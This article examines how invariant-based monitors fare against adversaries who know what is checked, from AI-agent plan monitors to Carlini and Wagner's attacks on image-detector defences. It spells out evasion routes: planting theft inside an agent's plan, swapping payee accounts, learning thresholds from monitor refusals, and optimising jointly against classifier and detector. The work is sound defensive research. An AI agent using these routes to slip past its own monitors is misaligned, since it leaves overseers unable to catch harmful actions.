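# Whether invariant-based monitors survive adversaries that know which invariant is checked

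## What does an invariant-based monitor check, and what can its adversary know?

An invariant-based monitor is a program that watches another system and raises an alarm when an invariant, a condition that holds in normal operation, stops holding. Intrusion detectors in computer security have long worked this way, looking for users who work at odd hours or read far more data than usual. Developers now apply the idea to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages and changing files. The method doesn't require anyone to list every harmful act in advance, but someone who knows the invariant can satisfy it and still do harm.

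Suppose a company asks an agent to pay three invoices. The agent first writes a plan to open the invoices, check the amounts against the orders, and send three payments. A monitor then compares each action with the plan before the action runs. If the agent tries to email the customer list to an outside address, the monitor blocks it because no step of the plan covers it. In this example, the plan is the reference, which is what the monitor compares the behaviour with.

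An adversary who knows about the comparison can evade it in at least two ways. It can get the theft into the plan ("send a backup of the customer list to the archive"), so that the plan and the action match. It can also leave the plan alone and swap the account number on one of three planned payments, so that the number of payments still matches the plan.

Working systems differ a good deal in what they use as the reference. In *Soteria* (2026), a framework for language-model agents, the reference is a set of written rules. The agent plans first but may drift from its plan when it acts, so a monitor adds each proposed tool call to the list of calls made so far and blocks it if the longer list would break a rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that relies largely on the user's request. A second model reads the request and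 the action the agent proposes, and judges whether the request covers the action. A reference can also be a second model's answer, a physical sensor, or the reading of a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activations.

### The check as a score, and the adversary's problem

The usual way to write all this down comes from work on spam and malware filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, treated a filter as a function g that gives each input x a number, plus a threshold that turns the number into a verdict. Calling the threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm when

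g(x) > τ.

In the bill-paying case, x is the plan and the proposed action, and g measures how badly they conflict. A yes-or-no check like the one in *Soteria* fits the same form, with g equal to 0 or 1 and τ between the two.

The adversary then needs an x that does the harm and also keeps g(x) ≤ τ. Meeting either condition alone is usually easy. For example, emailing out the customer list does the harm, and paying the invoices honestly keeps g low. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) broke ten detectors of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Its informed attacks searched for images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

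Biggio and colleagues add a limit on effort. Starting from an attack x₀ that works but looks suspicious, their adversary looks for the x that

minimises g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ D,

where d is a distance and D the largest change the adversary can afford. For a spammer, d might count the words altered, since too many changes ruin the message. For images, d is the distortion, often measured as L2 (ordinary straight-line distance over all pixels) or L-infinity (the largest change to any one pixel). It may seem odd to minimise g when getting just under τ would do, but a defender can defeat an attack that only just passes by moving the threshold a little.

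### Who the adversary is

The classic adversary is an outsider who alters the system's input, for example by changing the pixels of a photograph or planting instructions in a web page that an agent will read (a prompt injection). The outsider usually does not write the plan or the action and has to influence both through the input.

The monitored model can also be the adversary if it pursues a goal of its own. It then both writes the plan and performs the action, and may only need to describe the harmful step as innocent to make the two agree. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see such models in practice, but its design still guards against a persuasive agent. The monitor receives the agent's commands but not its explanations, so that no argument in the transcript can sway the verdict.

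A training process can also act as the adversary. If developers reward a model for passing the check, or discard versions that fail it, training favours whatever passes, which might be honest behaviour or harmful behaviour that happens to keep g low. Nobody has to plan the deception, and the model need not know that a monitor exists. Training still makes use of the monitor's verdicts on a very large number of attempts, which would be useful to a human attacker.

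The same monitor may also catch plain errors, but these are a different problem from deliberate evasion. Anthropic tuned its monitor to agents that overstep out of eagerness or misunderstanding, and measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases of overeager action. An agent that oversteps by accident doesn't try to look compliant, so that figure doesn't measure how often the monitor would miss one that does. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of attacks on models that predict how their surroundings will change, states that neither coping with random corruption nor being tested against one fixed attack shows anything about how a defence would perform against an adaptive adversary. An adaptive adversary designs its attack after the monitor is in place, knowing how the monitor works.

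### What the adversary knows

Carlini and Wagner sort adversaries into three levels. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the underlying system without knowing that there is a monitor. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the monitor's design and how it was trained, but has neither the trained monitor nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge adversary also has the monitor's parameters. Other work uses the labels white-box, grey-box, black-box and no-box, in order from full access to none. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box became the usual test because it permits the strongest attacks. White-box means the same as perfect knowledge, except that if the defence draws random numbers as it runs, the attacker knows how it draws them but not which ones come up (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated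 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*).

In the bill-paying case, the zero-knowledge adversary has the agent email the customer list and gets caught. The perfect-knowledge adversary knows that the comparison ignores account numbers. The limited-knowledge adversary knows only that a monitor compares payments with a plan, so it has to build a similar monitor, find an attack that passes it, and hope the attack also passes the real one.

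An adversary can improve its stand-in with responses from the real monitor, and deployed systems do provide them. When Anthropic's monitor blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and may try something else. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a human. This is sensible when the agent has made a mistake, but a hostile agent could use the refusals to learn where the threshold lies.

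Security engineers assume that the adversary knows the whole design, although some real attackers know less. The assumption follows a rule from 1883, when August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist writing about military ciphers for the telegraph, required that an enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cipher must depend only on the choice of its keys, and the designer should treat everything else as public.

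The rule exists because secrets leak, and replacing a key takes a moment while replacing a design may take years. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to machine learning and lets the defender keep a secret if there is an efficient way to make a new one and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random offset added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By this standard, the fact that a monitor compares actions with the plan is a poor secret, because changing it means building a different monitor. A single leaked document would also reveal it. Anthropic published its own monitor's design on its website, including which parts of the transcript the monitor receives.

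A monitor that withstands an adversary with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard success against unaware attackers as a bare minimum that in no way suggests the defence will hold against later attacks. An attacker needs to find only one way past the monitor, while the defender has to show that there is none. Some adversaries lack full knowledge, however. A monitored model, for example, normally cannot read its monitor's weights. A monitor that fails against an adversary with full knowledge might hold for some time against such a model, but that claim needs its own evidence.

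### Reading the numbers when harm is rare

A monitor's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold τ raises both. Anthropic's figures show this tradeoff. A fast first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

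Suppose a monitor handles 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, with a false-positive rate of 5%. It detects 98% of the harmful actions when attackers are unaware of it, but 5% after they learn what it checks.

| | Unaware attackers | Informed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 98 | 5 |
| Harmful actions missed | 2 | 95 |
| False alarms | 49,995 | 49,995 |
| Total alarms | 50,093 | 50,000 |
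| Alarms that are genuine | 1 in 511 | 1 in 10,000 |

A drop of that size is realistic. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026), a check on a robot's written plan flagged 98.9% of attacks before the attack adapted to the check and 5.5% afterward.

Even in the left-hand column, staff would have to investigate more than 500 alarms for each real one. In the right-hand column, only 1 in 10,000 alarms is real. That is also the share of harmful actions among all actions, so investigating alarms would work no better than picking actions at random. The total number of alarms falls by less than 0.2% from the left-hand column to the right, so staff who judged the monitor by how often it went off would not notice that it had stopped working.

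Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the underlying argument for computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that no one would respond to them.

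Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands. The experimenters had replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one, which the testers refused 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The example may overstate how common harm is. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. Those alerts count only what the monitor noticed. The example's 5% false-positive rate is in the middle of the range for agent monitors. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic checks flagged roughly 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.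 At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, the example would produce about 4,000 false alarms.

Papers in this field often report two other measures, AUC and the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate. AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random harmless case. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the attacks look more normal to the monitor than harmless cases do. AUC is useful for comparing monitors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over thresholds that would produce too many false positives in practice. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, preferably 1%.

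The bypass rate is the share of successful attacks that the monitor accepts, so it leaves out attacks that fail because of the effort to look normal. If all 100 harmful actions in the example still do their damage after the attackers adapt, and the monitor accepts 95 of them, the bypass rate is 95%. If adapting makes 40 of them fail, and the monitor accepts 57 of the remaining 60, the bypass rate is still 95%.

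### Cost of faking and slack

That loss is one burden an informed adversary may have to accept to satisfy the invariant. Others are more distortion, more computation, or less harm from each attack. If a distance d measures the size of a change, a natural measure of the burden is the size of the smallest change that does the harm and passes the monitor, minus the size of the smallest change that does the harm when there is no monitor. If the difference is near zero, an informed adversary can pass the check with almost no extra change, however well the monitor performs against other adversaries.

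Slack is the harmful behaviour that remains possible while the invariant holds. In the bill-paying case, it includes swapping the account number. The company could catch the swap by having the monitor also compare each account with a register of suppliers, but it would then get a false alarm whenever a supplier really changed banks. An overpayment to a genuine supplier would still pass. Slack is separate from the cost of faking, since a monitor may leave a lot of harm possible but hard to carry out, or only a little that anyone could carry out immediately.

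*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports figures for something close to both. An attacker who knows the monitor's rule controls an agent through runs of up to 24 tasks. The monitor tests whether the violation rate stays at or below 5%, and ends the run once the evidence that the rate is higher reaches a fixed level. The attacker achieves 12 violations per run without the monitor and 3.81 with it. The number falls partly because the attacker attempts harm on 68% of tasks instead of 99%, and partly because early stopping shortens the average run to about 12 tasks.

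The alarm went off in 45 of the 48 monitored runs, so most of the remaining harm came before an alarm rather than from violations that never triggered one. This makes 3.81 a looser measure than slack in the strict sense. It is also probably too low, since the best possible strategy in a simplified model of the same contest yields 5.62 violations. That suggests the attacker in the experiment was some way from the worst the monitor could face.

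## What happened to the first adversarial-example detectors under informed attack?

By 2016 researchers had proposed many ways to make image classifiers classify adversarial examples correctly, and hardly any had worked. Several groups then turned to the seemingly easier task of adding a monitor that rejects any image that looks tampered with. Each group picked a condition that ordinary images seemed to meet and adversarial ones seemed to violate. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors from the first seven papers of this kind. By their count, five of the ten made a fully informed attack no harder, three made it a little harder, and two helped only on simple images.

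Carlini and Wagner used two standard image sets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, each 32 by 32. Their classifiers correctly labelled 99.4% of ordinary MNIST images and 91.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They could not get code for seven of the ten detectors, even on request, so they rebuilt those from the published descriptions. The rebuilt detectors may differ from the originals, but Carlini and Wagner discussed four of the seven with researchers who had proposed them.

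Each detector faced up to three adversaries, with zero, perfect and limited knowledge of it. The limited-knowledge test is informative only for a detector that catches the zero-knowledge adversary but fails against the perfect-knowledge one. If the zero-knowledge adversary already evades the detector, attackers don't need to know about it.

### The attack step by step

Start with a classifier that has no monitor. The network gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Write Z(x)ᵢ for the logit of label i on image x. The attacker picks a wrong label t and searches for an image x′ that

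minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second is a loss, ℓ, that measures how far the classifier still is from giving the wrong label:

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The difference inside the outer brackets is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score. It becomes negative when the target has the highest score, and κ sets the margin beyond which raising the target's score further no longer improves the attack's objective. With κ = 0, the classifier only just gives the wrong label. A larger κ produces a high-confidence adversarial example, which requires more distortion but is more likely to fool other models.

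The search uses gradient descent. The program works out how a small change in each pixel would alter the total, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The number c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the image keeps its correct label, and if it is too large, the image gets the wrong label but changes more than necessary. In their earlier paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner searched for a good c in 20 rounds, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each.

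The informed attack adds the detector. Suppose the detector also gives a raw score, D(x), and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. Carlini and Wagner merged classifier and detector into a single function G, which has the N ordinary labels plus one that means "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the ordinary labels,

G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra label.

If the strongest ordinary label scores 8 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra label scores 12, so G classifies the image as adversarial. If D(x) is −0.25, the extra label scores 6 and G chooses the ordinary label. An image that G assigns to the target label therefore both fools the classifier and passes the detector, so the attacker can run the old attack on G as a single network. For detectors that didn't suit this merger, the attack added a second penalty to the loss that drops to zero once the detector accepts the image.

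### Detectors that are networks themselves

The most direct way to build a detector is to train one on adversarial images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, retrained the classifier with an extra label for adversarial images. Gong and colleagues kept the classifier and trained a separate network to classify each image as adversarial or not.

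In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, both detectors caught nearly all attacks by adversaries unaware of them (98.5% and 98%), but none by informed adversaries. Evading the detectors took only about 10% to 13% more distortion, with the mean rising from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 with the extra label and 2.31 with the separate network. On CIFAR, which neither team had claimed to protect, the detectors performed poorly even against unaware attackers, flagging 40% of harmless images in order to catch 70% of attacks.

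In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built a detector that took its input from the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. They also attacked their own detector, which was unusual at the time, using an adversary that maximised a weighted mix of the classifier's error and the detector's error. At some weightings the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. They then trained a new detector against this adversary, and its accuracy stayed above 70% at every weighting.

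That 70% accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because on an even mix of attacks and ordinary images, a detector can reach it by catching 70% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 30% of the ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the detector on a fixed set of adversarial images, so their attack did not test the hardened version. It succeeded completely against the ordinary version. Mean distortion on CIFAR rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

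In hindsight, detectors that are themselves neural networks were the least promising family. Adversarial examples exist because small changes to an input can make a network output almost anything. These detectors have the same weakness, and the attacker already has a tool for exploiting it.

### The blank border of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, tried a simpler detector. Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of patterns, called components, ranked by how much the images in a set vary along them. Ordinary images hardly vary along the lowest-ranked components, but adversarial images did, and a detector that measured only this variation reached an AUC of 1 on MNIST. Every digit made with one simple attack lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for ordinary images.

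Carlini and Wagner traced the gap of 10 billion standard deviations to an artifact of MNIST. The dataset's makers centred smaller images on a 28-by-28 grid, so the pixels around the edge are nearly always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components describe mostly these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical deviation along them is therefore less than about 10⁻¹⁵ of the overall spread, so almost any change to a border pixel amounts to a huge number of standard deviations. Attacks at the time changed border pixels because nothing in their loss functions discouraged it.

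An attacker who knows about the check can leave the blank border pixels alone. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial digits that changed only the higher-ranked components, and the detector accepted them. On CIFAR images, which have no blank border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images, even when the attacker was unaware of the check.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried an informed attack themselves. They added penalties to the loss that were meant to keep the suspicious quantity within one standard deviation of its ordinary average. The search produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of CIFAR images. They took this as a sign that normal-looking values are hard for an attacker to reach, but the search itself was more likely at fault. Their penalties become infinite at the edge of the allowed range, and on MNIST that range is so narrow that one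 ordinary step in a border pixel would overshoot it by many orders of magnitude.

Bhagoji and colleagues used the same observation to restrict the classifier's input to the highest-ranked components, so that an attacker can't use the rest. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions. The most robust kept 25 components and required nearly three times as much distortion as the same network with all 784. But the defence used a basic fully connected network, and an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was both more accurate and harder to attack. When Carlini and Wagner added the same restriction to a convolutional network, it made no difference.

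Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, came closest to anticipating the general problem. They applied principal component analysis to a hidden layer of the classifier and found that the low-ranked components separated adversarial from ordinary images with more than 99% accuracy. They abandoned this detector because those components contribute almost nothing to the label, so an attacker who knew about the defence could remove traces of the attack from them without weakening it.

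They built a different detector, a chain of simple classifiers on statistics from successive layers, and chose statistics without usable gradients to try to block gradient-based attacks. Carlini and Wagner did not need to test that defence, because the detector already performed poorly when the attacker was unaware of it. Against the older attack in the original paper, the first classifier in the chain caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 62% on MNIST with a false-positive rate of 37%. Since any one classifier can reject an image, the whole chain rejected 92% of harmless MNIST images and 98% of harmless CIFAR images.

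Li and Li also proposed blurring each image slightly by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. When attackers didn't know about the blur, it undid 80% of the attacks that had barely succeeded. But the blur acts as a fixed layer at the front of the network, so Carlini and Wagner could attack it and the classifier together. This took no more distortion than attacking the classifier alone.

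### Nearness to the training images

Two of the ten detectors came from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They started from a picture that many researchers shared. Of all possible arrangements of pixels, real images occupy only a thin region, and adversarial changes, which mean nothing to a human viewer, must push an image out of it. Their density detector estimates how close an image is to that region. Write φ(x) for the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer. If the classifier gives x the label t, the detector computes

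K(x) = the average of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²) over training images s with label t,

and raises an alarm when K(x) is too low. An image the classifier calls a 3 should resemble, in the classifier's own terms, the 3s it learned from.

The assumption was wrong on CIFAR. Carlini and Wagner compared each image with its nearest adversarial version, and the adversarial one had the higher density 80% of the time. Higher density was supposed to indicate a normal image, so no density threshold could have worked.

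On MNIST, the detector usually caught attackers who were unaware of it, and informed attackers had to distort images more to evade it. The informed attack adds the penalty max(−log K(x′) − ε, 0) to the loss, with ε set so that the penalty vanishes once the image's density is higher than that of half the training images. It first finds an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually catches, and then adjusts that image until the detector accepts it. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 with no detector to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice that something is wrong with the image.

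Biggio and colleagues had used a term similar to this penalty in their 2013 attack, rewarding samples that resemble known legitimate ones. Their searches sometimes entered regions with no training data, where the filter's output was unpredictable, and they added the term to prevent this rather than to beat a density detector. They also expected it to require more changes to each sample, and on MNIST it did.

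Carlini and Wagner plausibly attribute the density check's success on digits to its similarity to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images most similar to it. Earlier work had found a nearly identical method hard to fool on MNIST. The attacker has to fool both the original classifier and a second, more robust one, which is harder than correcting some border pixels.

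### Dropout, and an attack that failed for the wrong reason

The other detector from Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network on each pass. They left it on after training and ran each image through the network many times. The hope was that a real image would get the same label whichever units were off, while an adversarial image would depend on a fragile coincidence and get different labels. If Fᵣ(x) is the list of label probabilities in run r, the uncertainty is

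U(x) = average of ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖average of Fᵣ(x)‖².

This is the sum over labels of the variance in each label's probability across the runs. It is zero if every run gives the same probabilities, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold τ.

Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs per image. When the attacker was unaware of the detector, it caught 75% of their adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR. They then tried the method that had beaten the trained networks, replacing the detector's score in the merged function G with U(x) − τ. This informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Someone testing their own defence might easily have stopped there and reported that it resists informed attackers.

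The loss U caused the trouble because it is built from probabilities, not logits, and probabilities respond very unevenly to changes in the image. With two labels, the derivative of a label's probability with respect to the gap between their logits is about one in a million when the correct label leads by 14 logits, but one in four when the labels are tied. For losses built on probabilities, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one.

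No single c works across that range. The search needs an enormous c to start moving, but that value is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the time the image nears the wrong label. The search then pushes the image toward that label without limiting the distortion. In the earlier paper's average case, an attack on an undefended MNIST classifier found an adversarial example 44% of the time with a loss on probabilities and 100% of the time with the same loss on logits, even though adversarial examples existed in both cases.

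For the second attempt Carlini and Wagner dropped U from the loss altogether. They took K copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary logit losses:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′).

If enough fixed copies give the same wrong label, a fresh random copy will almost certainly give it too, so the uncertainty falls even though the attack does not target it directly. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR. The CIFAR figure is about five times the usual one. Attackers later used averaging over randomness against many other defences.

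Feinman and colleagues' data contained a hint that this would work. One of their test attacks kept altering images well after their labels changed, and on CIFAR only 4% of the resulting images had higher uncertainty than the originals. When a network misclassifies an image by a wide margin, it does so consistently, so the uncertainty score stays low. Feinman and colleagues relied on the density score to catch such images, and the detector they recommended combined the two scores. Carlini and Wagner attacked the scores separately, so an attack on the combination might have required more distortion than either of their attacks did.

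*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* warned that the obvious choice of loss function often makes a defence look much stronger than it is, and bad choices continued to mislead researchers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a later defence that combined several detectors. The defence's designers had rightly tested it with an adaptive attack, but the attack's loss pushed up the scores of all the detectors except the true label's, which wasted the limited distortion available.

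### What the extra distortion amounts to

L2 distortions for MNIST and CIFAR are hard to compare because a CIFAR image has 3,072 values (one for each colour of each pixel) and an MNIST image has 784. Dividing the distortion by the square root of the number of values gives a typical change per value, as a share of the range from black to white.

| Detector | Images | Mean L2 distortion | Typical change |
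|---|---|---|---|
| None | MNIST | 2.05 | 7.3% |
| Extra label | MNIST | 2.26 | 8.1% |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.31 | 8.3% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 3.68 | 13.1% |
| Density | MNIST | 3.81 | 13.6% |
| None | CIFAR | 0.169 | 0.3% |
| Inner layers | CIFAR | 0.227 | 0.4% |
| Dropout | CIFAR | 1.1 | 2.0% |

A fivefold rise on CIFAR remains invisible while a rise of less than double on MNIST does not, because the CIFAR attack begins with changes smaller than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Distortion also calls for some caution as a measure of how much a detector hinders an attacker, since the extra change matters only if someone looks at the image or if too much change would spoil its purpose. For a photograph that goes straight into an automated system, even a 13% change might not hinder the attacker at all.

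### Attackers without the parameters

A limited-knowledge attacker has only a stand-in for the detector, and so relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Transfer is common even between models trained on different data. Carlini and Wagner tested it by splitting the training images in half and training a defended model on each half. They attacked one model with full access to it, then tried the resulting images on the other.

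98% of the attacks transferred both with and without the extra-label detector. The detector raised the mean distortion from 5.1 to 5.3, or about 4%. Not knowing the model's parameters had a much larger effect, raising the distortion from about 2 to about 5, because an image has to be misclassified by a wide margin to also fool a different model. The attacker needs that extra distortion with or without a detector, so the detector isn't responsible for it.

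The other detectors did little better. Against the inner-layer detector, 84% of barely successful attacks transferred, and increasing the distortion by 28% raised that to 98%. With only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, the attacker could estimate density well enough to evade the density detector without extra distortion. Against the dropout detector, 90% of the MNIST attacks transferred unchanged, and 98% did when the mean distortion rose from 3.68 to 4.23.

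The dropout detector was hard to beat partly because even a perfect-knowledge attacker can't know which units will be off in the next run. The attack has to work on networks the attacker hasn't seen, much as a transferable attack does. On CIFAR, a transferable attack needs about four times the usual distortion, close to the fivefold rise that dropout caused. Carlini and Wagner called the dropout detector the only defence in their study that they had not completely broken.

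Transfer also weakens the case for combining several weak detectors into a strong one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had suggested. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) ran the separate network, the inner-layer detector and the density detector side by side on CIFAR and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. To adapt the attack, they only had to use the highest of the three scores as D(x) in the merged function G. Mean distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see.

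He and colleagues attribute this to transfer between detectors. Images made to beat only the separate network also passed the density detector 96% of the time and the inner-layer detector 43% of the time. But images made to beat the density detector passed the other two only 18% and 21% of the time, so transfer is probably only part of the explanation. An attacker who optimises against all three detectors at once doesn't have to rely on transfer.

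### Conditions that fitted the attacks of the day

The detectors' conditions came mostly from images that existing attack programs produced. One popular attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and moves every pixel by the same amount. It was designed for speed and does not minimise the change. When Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger attack, without trying to evade the detectors, six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than believed. The inner-layer detector had caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version they could train against the stronger attack caught 81% and flagged 28% of harmless images.

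Grosse and colleagues had argued that the difference didn't depend on which program made the adversarial examples. They wrote that adversarial examples must "by definition" differ statistically from the data on which a classifier performs well, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. But Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR classifier got 8.5% of ordinary test images wrong, so an image can fool a classifier without being unusual in any other way. Even when there is a real difference, a monitor can't use it unless it can measure it from the images it has.

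Grosse and colleagues also used a statistical test to check whether a batch of suspect images and a batch of ordinary ones could come from the same source. The test had detected the older attacks with batches of 50. Carlini and Wagner found that it failed to detect the stronger attack in batches of 100 on MNIST, or in a batch of all 10,000 test images on CIFAR. In a footnote to a later version of their paper, Grosse and colleagues accepted that attacks based on optimisation defeat their approach, but pointed out that such attacks take more computation. The extra computation is a burden on the attacker, though a modest one for images this small.

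An adversarial example only has to get the wrong label and stay close to the original image. Attack programs also disturbed the blank borders of digits and left traces in components that the label barely depends on, because their losses didn't penalize these side effects. They stopped doing so when the loss changed. The density and dropout checks were harder to satisfy on MNIST because they depend on the same features as the label, so removing side effects wasn't enough and the attacker had to produce a more thorough error.

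Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial images from ordinary ones. Their tests of ten detectors on two sets of small images can't rule out such a property. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

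## Does it help to check that two computations agree?

Some detectors don't depend on any property of the image itself. These detectors run two related computations on the same input and raise an alarm when the results differ too much:

g(x) = the distance between A(x) and B(x).

Here A is usually the classifier and B is a variation on it, such as the same classifier applied to a compressed copy of the image. On ordinary images both tend to be right, so they agree. As with the dropout detector, the hope is that a change that fools A won't also fool B.

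But A and B also agree when they make the same mistake. An informed attacker therefore needs an image that fools both in the same way. If B is nearly a copy of A, finding one may not be much harder than fooling A alone.

### Images with some of the detail removed

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compared a classifier's output before and after "squeezing" the image. One squeezer cuts the number of shades each pixel can take. Another, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. A third averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. Write f(x) for the list of label probabilities and s₁(x), s₂(x) and so on for the squeezed copies. The monitor raises an alarm when

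max over k of ‖f(x) − f(sₖ(x))‖₁ > τ.

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all labels. It is 0 if the two lists match and 2 if the classifier is certain of one label before squeezing and of a different one afterward. Xu and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of about 5%. The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These came from a range of existing attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

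The thresholds needed to get those figures differ enormously. MNIST's handwritten digits are already almost black and white, so squeezing barely affects them and τ could be 0.0029. On CIFAR-10, squeezing disturbs ordinary images so much that τ had to be 1.14, which allows large changes in the classifier's output. For example, if the classifier is 100% sure that a picture of a truck is a frog, and squeezing changes this to 43% frog and 57% truck, the picture still passes.

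The detector did worst against the crudest attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught 21% of images made with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, but nearly all of those made with Carlini and Wagner's much more refined attack. Xu and colleagues suspected this was because crude attacks change the image more. If so, an attacker could evade the detector by changing the image more.

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran standard attacks with no term for the detector and only raised κ, the margin by which the wrong label has to win. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack got past the detector 32% of the time with κ at 10 and 96% with κ at 50. The mean L2 distortion rose from 0.27 to 1.42, a typical change of 2.6% per pixel value. On MNIST, success rose from 0% to 87% as κ went from 10 to 40, and distortion rose from 1.96 to 3.59. As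 with dropout, a label that is wrong by a wide margin tends to stay wrong, so the two outputs the detector compares agree.

He et al. attacked the squeezers with full knowledge of them and found that smoothing did not make the attack harder. On MNIST, the attack needed a mean distortion of 1.38 with no defence, 1.29 with a 3-by-3 smoothing window, and only 0.61 with a 5-by-5 window. Reducing the number of shades did make the attack harder. With only black and white left, the mean rose to 3.86, because a dark pixel has to cross the midpoint before the squeezed image changes. On CIFAR-10, reducing each colour to eight shades raised the mean from 0.21 to 0.95, which is still too little to see. The full detector was not much stronger than the reduction in shades alone.

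Xu and colleagues replied that this attack had faced a much looser threshold, 0.3076 instead of 0.0029. Against their own MNIST detector, it succeeded 68% of the time instead of 100%. It took about 20 seconds per image, some 60 times as long as the ordinary attack. When they also limited the change in any pixel to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white), it succeeded 1% of the time.

The 1% figure probably overstates the defence's strength. The attack keeps L2 distortion low by changing some pixels a great deal, and Xu and colleagues clipped those changes to fit the limit. An attack that searched within the limit from the start might do better. The limit would still be a real obstacle, because a change of 0.3 can't push a pixel darker than 0.2 across the midpoint, and most pixels in a digit are close to 0 or 1.

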